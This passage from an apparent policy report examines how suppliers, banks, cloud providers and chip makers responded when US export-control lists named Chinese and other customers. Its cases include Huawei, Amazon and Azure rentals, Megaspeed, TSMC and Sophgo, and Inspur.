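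Many suppliers left late. Of the 14 departing suppliers with usable accounts, three left in 2021, five in 2022 and six in 2023. Bai and Li explain the delay with real options theory, an economic theory of decisions that are expensive to reverse. A company that has designed a component for Huawei would lose that investment by leaving, and the rules might ease next year, so it has reason to wait. Under this theory, it should leave only when conditions become bad enough to outweigh the value of keeping the option open.

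Suppliers with many other customers in the electronics sector were the most likely to leave. Those with about 2.7 times as many were roughly 21 percentage points more likely to do so. Debt, research spending and lobbying made no measurable difference. The decision therefore depended heavily on how easily a company could sell its output elsewhere, which the account-by-account calculation in the previous section leaves out. A supplier with good alternatives can leave as a precaution even when the legal risk is small.

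The new suppliers had less debt than competitors that stayed away, and after they entered, their return on assets was about 4.5 percentage points higher than that of comparable firms. One company's withdrawal may leave a profitable opening for another. But this result comes from only ten companies, which chose to enter because they expected to do well, so others could not count on the same profit.

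In their Huawei study, Bai and Li found no significant fall in profitability among the suppliers that stayed or those that left, but their samples were too small to distinguish a modest loss from none. They estimate that return on assets fell by 1.2 percentage points among suppliers that stayed, with a margin of error of nearly four points either way. The New York Fed study found a fall of about 1.6 points on a similar measure, which is well within that margin, so the two results are compatible.

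When BIS asked for comments on Huawei's temporary licences, it received 25. None came directly from the 52 suppliers that Bai and Li studied, but trade associations representing four of them did comment. The associations accepted the listing and asked for longer extensions and clearer licensing criteria. This fits the idea that uncertainty bothered suppliers at least as much as the restriction itself, though four companies are too few to prove it.

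### Where the listed customers went

Listed Chinese companies replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones, according to the New York Fed study. They formed about 50 to 60 per cent more new relationships with Chinese suppliers than similar unlisted companies, and their total number of suppliers did not change significantly. The evidence on listed companies is thin, because the study has only 211 yearly observations of them, compared with more than 271,000 of other companies.

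Suppliers in countries allied with the United States also benefited. Revenue at those with a listed Chinese customer rose by about 14 to 17 per cent relative to similar firms. The study gives the example of ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, which sold more to listed Chinese companies until the Dutch government restricted its exports too.

Investors seem to have expected listed companies to switch from American to Chinese suppliers. In *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, Liu and colleagues found that when BIS listed a Chinese company, its American suppliers' shares fell and its Chinese suppliers' shares rose. This agrees with the New York Fed study but is not a fully independent check, because Liu and colleagues also took their American supplier links from FactSet, according to a conference poster for their paper.

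A listed company may replace an American chipmaker with a Chinese one and keep the same number of suppliers but get fewer or worse chips, so counting suppliers can make the replacement look easier than it was. Three economists at MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, compared the accounts of listed and unlisted Chinese companies from 2012 to 2024 in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026). They estimate that a listing cut revenue by 58 per cent, employment by 33 per cent and total assets by 36 per cent. They found no significant effect on solvency, so listed companies tended to shrink without going out of business.

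The loss of American parts may not explain all of that decline, since foreign customers and investors could also have left. Still, the result suggests that a listed company is harmed when American suppliers withdraw. The amount of harm depends on whether another supplier can replace them.

### What banks did

Banks are the usual example of de-risking, since some have closed the accounts of money-transfer firms as a class to avoid penalties over money laundering or sanctions. A bank can also pull back from a company that merely sells to a listed one. The New York Fed study examined this using confidential loan records from 38 large American banks, covering 331 companies that export to China, 71 of which had a listed customer.

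After a listing, the banks' outstanding term loans to affected suppliers fell by about 47 per cent relative to their loans to similar borrowers, with a wide confidence interval of 13 to 67 per cent. The banks also charged higher interest margins and lent for shorter periods. They did not significantly change the suppliers' credit lines, which let a company borrow as needed, up to a limit.

The banks' response looks more like ordinary lending than de-risking. They kept credit lines open and priced the risk, whereas a bank trying to avoid exporters to China would have closed the lines too. Revenue and profits at affected suppliers had fallen, and a careful lender would respond to that even without knowing about the Entity List. The study cannot separate the banks' reaction to weaker finances from fear of being linked to a listed company.

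The loan records are also unsuitable for detecting de-risking of small customers because they include only loans above $1 million from banks with more than $50 billion in assets. A small trading company that lost its current account after a listing would not appear in them.

German companies responded differently to sanctions. Bai and Li describe a 2021 study in which Besedeš, Goldbach and Nitsch found that German non-financial companies cut their financial flows to sanctioned countries but did more business with other countries linked to those under sanctions. Their overall sales and employment did not fall. The New York Fed researchers think that sanctions usually do little damage at home because the targets are small, whereas China is a major market for American technology companies.

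The German companies may have found new customers, or they may have kept serving the old ones through neighbouring countries. The difference matters to export officials, but national figures look much the same in both cases. A recovery in a supplier's sales after a listing therefore doesn't necessarily mean that it has found new business.

### What carries over to AI suppliers

The New York Fed results apply most directly to companies that sell chips and servers, which face the same list and the same liability for re-export as the electronics firms in the study. The finding that suppliers did not replace lost customers within three years may be less relevant to them, because a chip company with more orders than it can fill can sell a listed customer's allocation to somebody else. Bai and Li's results suggest that such a company would drop the customer sooner than a company with spare capacity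 would, and would lose less by doing so.

Cloud hosts can reverse their decisions more cheaply than component makers. A component maker that stops supplying Huawei may have to scrap a design and retool a production line, whereas a host can close an account and later open another. In real options theory, firms have less reason to delay a decision that is cheaper to reverse, so hosts might withdraw sooner than component makers and return more readily if the rules became clearer. Nobody has tested this with listings, and a customer that has moved its data elsewhere may not want to return.

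The study provides much less evidence about research partners. Many of the listed organisations were universities or other institutions, but FactSet records commercial relationships, so it would not normally include a joint paper or student exchange. It would also miss free downloads from a model hub, which create no customer relationship. Research partners and model hubs also earn little or nothing from the listed party, so the revenue that persuaded some Huawei suppliers to stay would not influence them.

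The study's data include the 2019 listings of the facial recognition companies SenseTime and Megvii, but end before BIS listed Zhipu, a developer of language models, in January 2025. The affected suppliers are American, and most of the evidence comes from companies large enough to have publicly traded shares. A small server reseller in Singapore would have fewer staff to check customers. It might be more cautious than these companies, or see their withdrawal as a chance to win business.

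### After the June 2026 additions to the Pentagon's list

The Pentagon's Section 1260H list is a useful comparison because a firm that has no Pentagon business but drops a company for being on the list is, almost by definition, doing more than the law requires. The list imposes no licence terms that the firm could misread or re-export rules that it could fear breaking.

The June 2026 additions took the list from 134 entities to 188. Liu (2026), in *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms*, reported how the shares of five newly listed companies closed in Hong Kong on 9 June:

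| Company | Business | Change in share price |
|---|---|---|
| WuXi AppTec | Biotechnology | −3.7% |
| Alibaba | Online retail, cloud and AI | −1.4% |
| RoboSense | Sensors for vehicles and robots | −0.8% |
| BYD | Electric cars | +0.4% |
| Baidu | Search and AI | +0.5% |

Investors did not rush to sell. The wider market was also weak that day, so other news may partly explain the falls. These figures are not comparable with the 2.5 per cent fall in the New York Fed study, which adjusted for market movements and covered suppliers of listed companies. One day is too short to judge investors' response, since the mutual funds took up to three months to sell some of their shares in exporters to China.

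Legal experts told Liu that the listing could damage the companies' reputations and lead to limits on American investment. Crosignani and colleagues explain that the Treasury already has a separate list of companies that it connects with China's military industry, and that Americans may not buy or sell those companies' securities. An investor who expects a company to move from the Pentagon's list to the Treasury's might sell before being forced to.

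Selling early can be a mistake, however. Bai and Li cite earlier research which found that American investment in a country tends to fall when sanctions are looming and often returns once they are in force. The Pentagon also briefly removed the memory-chip makers CXMT and YMTC from its list in February 2026, then restored them in June. A partner that reacted to every change would have dropped them, taken them back and dropped them again within months.

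Alibaba and Baidu strongly rejected the Pentagon's description of them. That may reassure some partners, but a denial does not take a company off the list. It is too early to tell whether partners left. The New York Fed study used yearly records, and six months of data would not show a reliable change in customers or suppliers.

Partners that do business in China must also consider China's own lists. Squire Patton Boggs' *Dueling Lists*, a law firm's guide to China's response to the Section 1260H expansion, describes an "Unreliable Entity List" of several dozen companies. They commonly lose the right to trade with China or make new investments there. A separate Chinese export control list, with roughly 100 or more entries, blocks supplies of Chinese goods with both civilian and military uses. An American company that cuts ties with Alibaba to please investors at home could worry about how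 Beijing will react. If the company depends on Chinese parts, that worry may outweigh any reason American law gives it to leave.

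## What do cloud providers do when a customer is listed?

A company barred from buying advanced AI chips has often been able to rent them from a cloud provider. The chips stay in the provider's data centre, and the customer uses them over the internet. For years American export rules did not cover such rentals, so a provider that found a customer on the Entity List could usually go on serving it. Few cases are documented. In 2024 Chinese state bodies were using Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds to get round a ban on buying chips, and neither company seems to have stopped them. In 2025 Microsoft cut off an Indian oil refiner under sanctions, and a sanctioned prosecutor lost his Microsoft email.

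### Why renting a chip is different from buying one

In a January 2009 letter replying to a company's question, BIS said that export rules did not cover cloud computing, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user" (BIS, 2009). A listed party that rents computing power therefore receives no item that would need an export licence.

The letter's reasoning also applied to the customer's results. If a foreign customer processes data on rented machines and sends the output abroad, the customer gets the main benefit, and the provider does not normally count as the exporter. The provider also did not have to ask about the customer's nationality. A host could therefore lawfully serve a listed company without finding out that it was listed.

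A provider was still exporting in the ordinary sense if it sent the customer controlled software, or unpublished manuals and advice on using the system. The rule against knowingly helping with missile, chemical or biological weapons work also applied, because it covers services.

BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) extended the reasoning to software. A foreign customer that runs a program on an American server without downloading it has not received an export. Some foreign governments could therefore use encryption software in the cloud without the licence they would have needed to download it.

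The 2009 letter also warned that a provider might need a Treasury licence to serve some countries or people, since Treasury sanctions cover services. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* gives the example of a user in Iran. BIS does not consider it an export to let that user run a program remotely, but Treasury forbids it as a service to Iran. So an American cloud provider could rent servers to a company on the Entity List, but not to a person under blocking sanctions.

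A host relying on the 2009 letter was taking some risk. BIS wrote it for one company, based on the facts that company described, and warned that different facts might lead to different duties. The company asked about storing data and running set programs, eleven years before Nvidia released the A100 chip.

### What the Chinese tenders showed

In 2024 Reuters reviewed more than 50 tender documents that Chinese public bodies had published the previous year. It found at least 11 state-linked organisations seeking American chips, AI models or cloud services that they could not get otherwise, six of which named Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud. This kind of access did not violate American rules, according to *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud, rivals to access US chips, AI*, the Reuters story as carried by VOA.

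| Buyer | What it sought | Price | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen University | Amazon account with Nvidia A100 and H100 servers | $28,000 | Bought through a Chinese reseller |
| National Center of Technology Innovation for EDA (chip design) | Overseas Amazon account to use Anthropic's Claude 3 | $84,000 | Bought, according to its tender |
| Fujian Chuanzheng Communications College | Amazon account with access to clusters of over 4,000 A100s | $12,000 | Bought through a Chinese reseller |
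| Zhejiang Lab | Amazon computing power for its own language model | $26,000 | The lab says it did not go ahead |
| Sichuan University | 40 million tokens (units of text) for OpenAI models on Microsoft's Azure | Not stated | Bought through a Chinese reseller |
| Chongqing Changan Automobile | Azure accounts for OpenAI models | Not stated | Unknown |

The other five mostly wanted time on A100 chips and did not say whose cloud they would use. An institute of the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) made the largest request, for 500 servers with eight A100s each. Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen paid about $27,000 to rent one such server for four months.

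Amazon said it complied with all applicable American laws. It said the Fujian college had paid mainly for skills training, and the small cloud part of the contract used no restricted chips. Microsoft did not respond. OpenAI said its own services were not supported in China and Azure's version ran under Microsoft's policies. Anthropic said it did not allow customers in China to use Claude, although a Chinese company's subsidiary could use it from a supported country.

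Amazon seems to have sought Chinese customers and restricted them no more than the law required. Two former executives said that it had sales teams for Chinese clients, and the head of its China business promoted Claude 3 at a conference in Shanghai in May 2024. After Reuters asked for comment, Amazon added notes to dozens of Chinese-language posts saying that some services were not available in its China regions. It deleted several others, including one about a Chinese gaming firm that used Claude, without giving a reason. Publicity may have made it more cautious about marketing, or it may have been correcting misleading posts.

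The tenders are weaker evidence of how hosts choose to treat listed customers. Most of the named purchases went through Chinese resellers, so Amazon and Microsoft may not have known who was using the accounts.

These cases are also only indirect evidence about listings. The United States had restricted sales of these chips to all of China, so the buyers needed a cloud whether or not BIS had listed them. Reuters identified only one of the 11 buyers as on the Entity List, and it joined the list after its purchase. USTC's institute published its tender in March 2024, a company in Hefei had won it by April, and BIS listed the university in May. Reuters could not find out whose servers the Hefei company was renting. It would be most useful to know whether that host kept the servers running after the listing, as the law then allowed.

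### How BIS narrowed the freedom to rent

BIS first put pressure on hosts through guidance, without changing the regulations. In a policy statement of 13 May 2025, BIS (2025) named three activities that might need a licence if they helped train AI models for companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. An exporter might need one to send advanced chips to a cloud host that would use them for such training, a host to switch its existing chips to that training, and an American to provide any support or service for it.

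In each case the licence requirement depended on knowledge that the model would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Training a shopping assistant for a Chinese retailer remained lawful. But BIS stated that access to these chips for training had "the potential" to enable such uses. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) argued that the guidance, though not a regulation, gave exporters the "knowledge" that can trigger a licence requirement. A host that had read the guidance would find it harder to argue that it had no reason to ask how a Chinese customer's model would be used.

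A related red flag for chip sellers was a cloud company that could not confirm that its customers were headquartered outside China. A Malaysian host that wanted to keep buying Nvidia servers therefore had a reason to ask questions that the 2009 letter had said hosts could skip. The policy statement also warned foreign companies that BIS might put them on the Entity List for such training "even where no violation of the EAR occurs", so the host could be listed even if serving a Chinese AI developer was lawful.

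In January 2026 BIS began to consider licences to export some older AI chips, including Nvidia's H200, to China. For these chips, a listing does limit what a customer can rent, because the licence conditions restrict remote use by parties on the Entity List, as well as by users with parent companies in China and seven other places (Morrison Foerster, *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*). The buyer must screen out prohibited remote users, and the exporter must give BIS a list of remote users in certain countries (Federal Register, 2026).

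BIS then turned to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), published on 31 May, explains that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any company with a Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent, wherever that company is. BIS dates the requirement to November 2023, though news reports treated it as new. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies that License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* traces the confusion to May 2025, when BIS said it would not enforce a separate, worldwide set of chip controls known as the AI Diffusion Rule. Companies were unsure whether the 2023 requirement still applied. In June, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirmed that the guidance also covers servers containing the chips.

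NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that the May guidance did not require data centres already in operation to stop using the chips, and that suppliers could go on servicing them. The guidance probably made renting more attractive, since a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary that could not buy a server could still rent one from a host with no Chinese parent.

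The November 2026 rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies closed much of that route. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also covers data centres that take on such customers after buying their chips. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers. Hosts must look into who directly or indirectly owns their customers, which the 2009 letter did not require.

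Most of the purchases in the tenders would fall far below the new threshold of 12 million units of processing performance. An A100 counts for 4,992 units, so the USTC institute's 4,000 chips come to about 20 million and would need a licence. Tsinghua University, another of the 11, wanted at least ten servers with eight A100s each, or about 400,000 units. The single server in Shenzhen comes to about 40,000. But Morrison Foerster notes that the limit applies to the total across data centres that work as one, and suggests that operators consider separating the capacity that serves Chinese customers. The firm also urges companies to comment on how BIS calculates the total. Until the method is clear, a host near the limit has reason to turn away even small Chinese accounts.

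Hosts that were already over the limit when the rule came out have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". BIS reviews these applications case by case and does not promise approval. A host that depends on new American chips may prefer to drop the Chinese customer before the deadline. The rule is less than three weeks old, so there is no evidence yet of how many hosts will do this.

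### The bills in Congress

BIS describes the new restrictions as covering shipments to overseas data centres. A chip that stays in an American data centre is never exported, so the rule does not cover a Chinese customer who rents it remotely. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, Tang and Tran (2026) report that the experts they consulted thought limits on overseas hosts were "quite doable" but limits on American data centres were legally harder.

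The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit power over remote access to controlled technology where foreign use poses a serious national security or foreign policy risk, and would tell hosts which customers need a licence. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, but it still needed Senate approval. In late June, two members of the House introduced the Cloud Security Act to deal with the same gap. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) reported that this bill would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse of their services to the Commerce Department, which would make it easier for them to keep a doubtful customer and report it. One sponsor, Josh Gottheimer, said the bill would give companies "legal clarity".

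### When customers lost Microsoft's services

Nayara Energy runs one of India's largest oil refineries, and the Russian state oil company Rosneft owns about 49 per cent of it. The European Union put Nayara under sanctions on 18 July 2025. A few days later Microsoft suspended its services to the company, and staff lost their Outlook email and Teams accounts. Nayara went to the Delhi High Court, where it argued that Microsoft was withholding data and software Nayara had paid for, and that neither American nor Indian law required this. It said Microsoft had acted unilaterally on its own reading of European rules.

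Microsoft restored Nayara's services by 30 July, and the case ended. The company told the press that it was committed to its customers in India and was in talks with the EU about continuing the service. It did not say which rule had led to the suspension.

EU sanctions bind companies incorporated in the EU and business done there, but not an American parent company's business in India. Microsoft could have had a duty to suspend service if one of its European subsidiaries supplied or supported Nayara's accounts. If none did, the suspension went further than the sanctions required. Microsoft restored service quickly although the sanctions on Nayara had not changed, which suggests that it either found it had more legal freedom to serve Nayara than it first thought or decided that the dispute was a bigger problem than the legal risk.

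The other case concerned Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. In February 2025 President Trump ordered sanctions against him over the court's investigations of American and Israeli officials. The order forbade Americans to provide services to him or for his benefit. In May, the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

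Microsoft disputed the impression this gave, saying that it had never ceased or suspended services to the court and had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. Both versions could be true, since Khan lost his account while the court kept its service. Microsoft's wording leaves open whether Microsoft or the court's own administrators disconnected him, and on whose initiative.

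Press reports that year did not mention Khan getting the account back. In October 2025 the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* reported that the court planned to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package developed for the German public sector.

### Why some customers kept their service

Most of the difference comes from the kind of law involved. BIS had told cloud providers in writing that their service was not an export, so Amazon could cite that position when it kept serving Chinese customers. Khan was under blocking sanctions that covered services, so Microsoft had little choice about him personally, although it is debatable whether an account the court paid for was a service to him or to the court. His case is therefore poor evidence of over-compliance, except perhaps in how the disconnection happened.

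Nayara is the clearest example of a host withdrawing service when it was unclear whether it had to. Nayara is a large refiner and so a valuable customer, but uncertainty about which country's law applied seems to have mattered more. A multinational that breaks EU sanctions could face penalties in several countries at once, possibly enough to outweigh the value of even a large account.

A host's response also depended on whether it knew who the customer was. Microsoft knew who Nayara and Khan were because they used accounts under their own or their employer's name. A Chinese university that bought Azure tokens through a reseller was much harder to identify. If hosts mostly cut off the customers they can identify, those who buy through intermediaries escape the consequences faced by those who use their own names. The new duty to check ownership should reduce this difference, at least for the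 largest accounts.

Nayara could also fight back, because it had paid for its contract, had complained publicly and could turn to a court in its own country. Its service returned quickly, which supports the earlier suggestion that a host can reverse a withdrawal more easily than a component maker can, although one case does not prove it. By contrast, the court in The Hague never lost its service, but the fear of losing it was apparently enough to make it look for another supplier.

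These cases involve office software and small purchases of computing power, not an AI developer training a large model. American cloud providers faced a closer case in 2026, when the Pentagon designated Anthropic, whose models they sell.

### What a host can no longer see

A cloud host can keep monitoring how a customer uses its chips, while a chip seller usually loses track of a server once it has shipped. Tang and Tran point out that providers already measure each customer's use for billing and could, in principle, reduce or cut off access in real time. An ordinary customer record shows who pays, where the logins come from, how many chips the customer uses and for how long. With that information, a provider can notice when a small account suddenly asks for thousands of chips for a month, which is what a large training run looks like.

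A host that closes the account loses all of this, and the customer still needs the computing power. Tang and Tran expect tighter rules on cloud access to push some customers towards non-American providers or towards buying chips on the grey market. A Chinese customer could also come back through a reseller, as the buyers in the tenders did, and the host would still be serving the same user under somebody else's name. The Cloud Security Act would give hosts a way to report suspicious customers, but only those who were still their customers.

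Hosts do not see everything a customer does while it stays, however. The company that wrote to BIS in 2008 said it could not see which programs its customers ran. A customer using many chips for long hours might be running a weapons simulation, a weather model or a chatbot. A customer can also hide a job by splitting it. Several experts Tang and Tran consulted thought that if a customer could spread a sensitive job over about ten clusters, the threshold for scrutiny might have to fall to about a tenth of the size that officials care about. To connect the pieces, a host would have to compare payments, login times and patterns of use across many accounts, most of them belonging to lawful users such as researchers and start-ups.

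When a cloud host stops serving a listed laboratory that trains large models under its own name, it loses a fairly good view of how much computing the laboratory uses and when, along with the power to stop that use. It loses little by dropping an anonymous buyer who goes through two resellers, because it had little view of that buyer's computing or control over it.

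## How do chip makers and distributors respond?

When a chip maker drops a customer, it loses less information than a cloud host would, but it may lose far more money. Nvidia still put Megaspeed, which rented out Nvidia's chips from data centres in South-East Asia, on an internal blacklist 17 months before the US government listed it. Other suppliers stopped selling to a listed company, checked the rules and then resumed sales, sometimes through a subsidiary that the government had not named. The main difference seems to be whether the seller had reason to think its own products had been diverted.

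### Megaspeed, from the investigation to the listing

The Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026) set out the history of the case in a joint statement on 16 November, a week before the listing. The dates for Megaspeed's two landlords come from Hindustan Times' *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opens an investigation after noticing suspicious activity |
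| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. American agents and Singaporean officers check Megaspeed in person and interview its chief executive |
| February 2026 | Bridge Data Centres removes Megaspeed from its Malaysian facilities |
| 23 November 2026 | BIS announces the listing of Megaspeed and six other companies |
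| 24 November 2026 | DayOne, another landlord, starts contacting its lenders about cutting ties |

The two departments did not say whether Nvidia acted before or after the June inspection. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, testified to the Senate Banking Committee that Nvidia had tried to inspect the equipment and stopped supplying Megaspeed after it resisted, according to The News International's *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (2026). Huang had an interest in presenting Nvidia as vigilant, but his account is compatible with the departments' dates, since a request from investigators would give any seller a reason to inspect the equipment.

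It is less clear whether deliveries stopped. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia shipped over $800 million in AI hardware to blacklisted partner* (2026) describes a report that Nvidia kept supplying Megaspeed after blocking it. That contradicts Huang's testimony, unless the block applied only to new orders, or unless server makers delivered machines containing chips they had already bought. The joint statement shows when Nvidia decided to stop selling, but not when the last server was delivered.

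Nvidia was probably not over-complying, because a customer resisting an inspection is a serious red flag. The listing was based on risk, not on proof that Megaspeed had diverted chips. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Bot Mutiny found no reports of criminal charges against it as of 24 November.

### What an internal "no sell" list does

Exporters normally check each order against the government's lists, and many also keep their own list. This lets staff refuse to quote, sell or ship to a customer that no government has named. A company can add a name within hours, and it does not have to publish the list, give reasons or hear appeals.

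A chip maker's internal list is faster than the Entity List but much narrower. Nvidia's list binds only Nvidia, and most buyers get its chips inside servers built by other companies, so a block works only if Nvidia tells those companies and they cooperate. The list does not stop a trader from selling second-hand servers, and a rival chip maker may never hear of it.

Outsiders may also be unable to tell from a block what the seller believes. In October 2025, four months after blocking sales to Megaspeed, Nvidia told reporters that it had found no reason to think Megaspeed had diverted its products. A company can hold that view and still refuse to sell, because the block protects it if the view turns out to be wrong. But anyone relying on Nvidia's public comments, such as a bank or a landlord, would not have known about the block.

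A public listing gives everyone the same warning and lets the customer ask for removal, however slim its chances. With no listing to appeal, Megaspeed could only ask Nvidia to reconsider.

### Alibaba's unit Apex

Apex, which BIS listed in the same rule as Megaspeed, was Megaspeed's customer. In January 2024 it signed a service agreement that, according to a person close to Alibaba, allowed it to rent computing power. In June it paid Megaspeed up to nearly $474 million in advance. Stanciuc (2026), in *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties*, reports that Megaspeed began importing Nvidia chips within a week of the payment.

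The person close to Alibaba described the payment as a deposit, which is plausible because small cloud companies often wait for a guaranteed customer before they order chips. Apex could rent advanced chips without a licence but not buy them, so its money could help pay for hardware it could not have ordered itself.

A chip maker that checks only the buyer can miss where the demand comes from. Nvidia's customer, Megaspeed, was a Singapore company, but much of the demand came from Alibaba. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia AI chip deals worth $13.3 billion linked to Alibaba subsidiary* (2026) puts Megaspeed's Nvidia chip contracts at $13.3 billion, including major deals with Apex.

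Sellers already needed a licence to send Apex advanced chips, so the listing mainly affects its supply of ordinary equipment and software. The listing may also weaken the collateral for Apex's deposit. Liang found that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, had pledged IT and network equipment to Apex. To take over American servers under that pledge, Apex would probably need a licence that officials would normally refuse.

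Stanciuc notes that it is unclear what findings led BIS to include Apex. If BIS listed it for financing and renting, other customers of small cloud companies have reason to worry about deals that were lawful when they signed them, but they have much less reason if BIS has unpublished evidence of diversion. A cautious company that does not know which is true will assume that BIS listed Apex for financing and renting.

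### What the listing added

By November 2026, Nvidia had little left to withdraw, at least officially. The listing mattered more to companies that had received no request for records. Speedmatrix rented 18 megawatts of capacity from DayOne, enough to run roughly 10,000 advanced chips. DayOne contacted its lenders the day after BIS announced the listing and promised to end its relationship with Speedmatrix within 90 days.

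Renting out space is not an export, so the listing alone did not require DayOne to evict its tenant. But DayOne had been planning a multibillion-dollar share offering in the United States, and people familiar with the matter said it would have to cut every link to Megaspeed to win investors back. It may also have feared liability for storing smuggled servers.

Malaysia's trade ministry then asked for more than American law does. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that the ministry had the country's investment agency tell data-centre operators not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them with services. A landlord that complies may be doing more than the Entity List requires but only what its own government wants. Counting every such eviction as over-compliance would therefore overstate how much bystanders do by choice.

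Bridge Data Centres, owned by the investment firm Bain Capital, removed Megaspeed nine months before the listing, after news of the investigation became public. American banks that had lent to Bridge's Malaysian facility responded by tightening the wording of their loan documents. They kept the borrower but shifted more of the legal risk onto it, much as the banks in the New York Fed study kept lending on stricter terms.

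### TSMC and Sophgo

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, also cut off a customer before the United States listed it. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a chip made by TSMC. The footnote to Huawei's Entity List entry barred TSMC from making that chip for Huawei without a licence.

TSMC traced a matching design to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and suspended shipments. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop supplying certain advanced AI chips to Chinese customers generally. BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025, about three months after TSMC suspended shipments.

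But TSMC withdrew too late to prevent the diversion, even though it did so before the listing. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025, citing government officials, that TSMC had made more than two million of these chips and that Huawei had them. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more.

TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo mainly because it had found what looked like its own product in the hands of another company that was already listed, and it would have made any further shipment to Sophgo knowing this. The Nvidia case is similar, since investigators were asking about Nvidia's own sales. In both cases the seller faced possible liability for past and future shipments, which is a stronger reason to stop than a guess that BIS will list a customer.

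### Inspur and the suppliers that came back

Inspur is one of the world's largest server makers and has been a major buyer of American processors. In March 2023 BIS listed the parent company, Inspur Group, but not Inspur Electronic Information, the subsidiary that makes most of the servers and trades separately on the Shenzhen stock exchange. Suppliers could therefore keep selling to the subsidiary, subject to the general controls on advanced chips for China.

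American suppliers reportedly paused deliveries, then resumed them to the subsidiaries. This is consistent with Inspur Electronic Information's revenue, which fell by about 29 per cent year on year in the first half of 2023 and rose by about 74 per cent in 2024. The listing cannot explain all of this, because Chinese demand for AI servers surged in 2024 and a shortage of AI chips may have held back sales in 2023.

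BIS listed six Inspur subsidiaries, including the main server maker, in March 2025. Until then, the suppliers had traded lawfully for two years with a group that the government regarded as a threat.

The suspended affiliates rule would not cover every company with ties to Inspur. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that Aivres, a Californian server company about one-third owned by Inspur, had sold Nvidia servers to an Indonesian telecoms company whose customer for them was a Chinese AI firm. Inspur's stake in Aivres is below the rule's 50% threshold. Aivres is also American, so BIS cannot put it on the Entity List under the regulation it normally uses.

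Pausing deliveries can be sensible even when the sales turn out to be legal. Intel briefly held back some deliveries to Inspur in July 2020, shortly after the Pentagon named Inspur as a company linked to China's military. The Pentagon's list did not forbid the sales, but BIS had just tightened its rules on sales to military users in China, and suppliers had to work out whether Inspur counted as one.

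Micron, an American maker of memory chips, did the same with Huawei in 2019. It stopped all shipments when BIS listed Huawei in May, then decided that some of its products fell outside the export rules and resumed selling those within about six weeks. Micron could afford lawyers to work out exactly which products the rules covered, and it had a strong reason to do so because Huawei was its largest customer at the time.

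### Nettrix, a new company with familiar managers

A listed company's managers can also start a new company that is not on the list. BIS listed Sugon, a Chinese maker of supercomputers and servers, in June 2019. Some of its former executives then founded Nettrix, which grew into one of China's largest makers of AI servers. *The New York Times* reported the connection in August 2024 and found that Nettrix had worked with American companies including Nvidia and Intel. BIS listed Nettrix in March 2025, in the same round as the Inspur subsidiaries and nearly six years after Sugon.

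Sales to Nettrix before then were not illegal merely because of who had founded it. The affiliates rule would have covered Nettrix only if Sugon or another listed company owned at least half of it. Former employees are free to start a business, and a seller that refused everyone who had once worked at a listed company would punish many people who had left for good reasons.

A seller can still look for signs that the new company continues the old one, such as shared premises, the same customers, or a founding date soon after the listing. After Russia invaded Ukraine, American officials warned exporters to be wary of trading companies set up after 24 February 2022. A similar warning tied to the date of each major listing would have drawn attention to Nettrix early, although it would also have flagged ordinary start-ups.

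### Which response is typical?

These cases came to light because investigators or journalists pursued them, so counting them cannot show how often each response occurs. A chip maker that quietly stopped selling to a customer it rightly suspected would rarely make the news.

Large suppliers probably most often respond to a listing by pausing sales and then resuming them. Micron, Intel and the Inspur suppliers fit this pattern, as does the broader evidence on Huawei, which kept nearly half of its American suppliers. Resuming seems to depend mainly on finding a lawful way to do so, through an unlisted subsidiary, a product outside the rules or a licence. Suppliers appear to need a more specific reason than political risk to withdraw before a listing. Nvidia and TSMC both had evidence or questions about particular shipments, and neither case suggests that chip makers routinely drop valuable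 customers because they fear a future listing.

Sales through a listed company's successor may be underestimated. Reporters found Nettrix because it had become large and its founders' earlier jobs were easy to trace. A dozen small trading companies with nominee directors would be harder to find.

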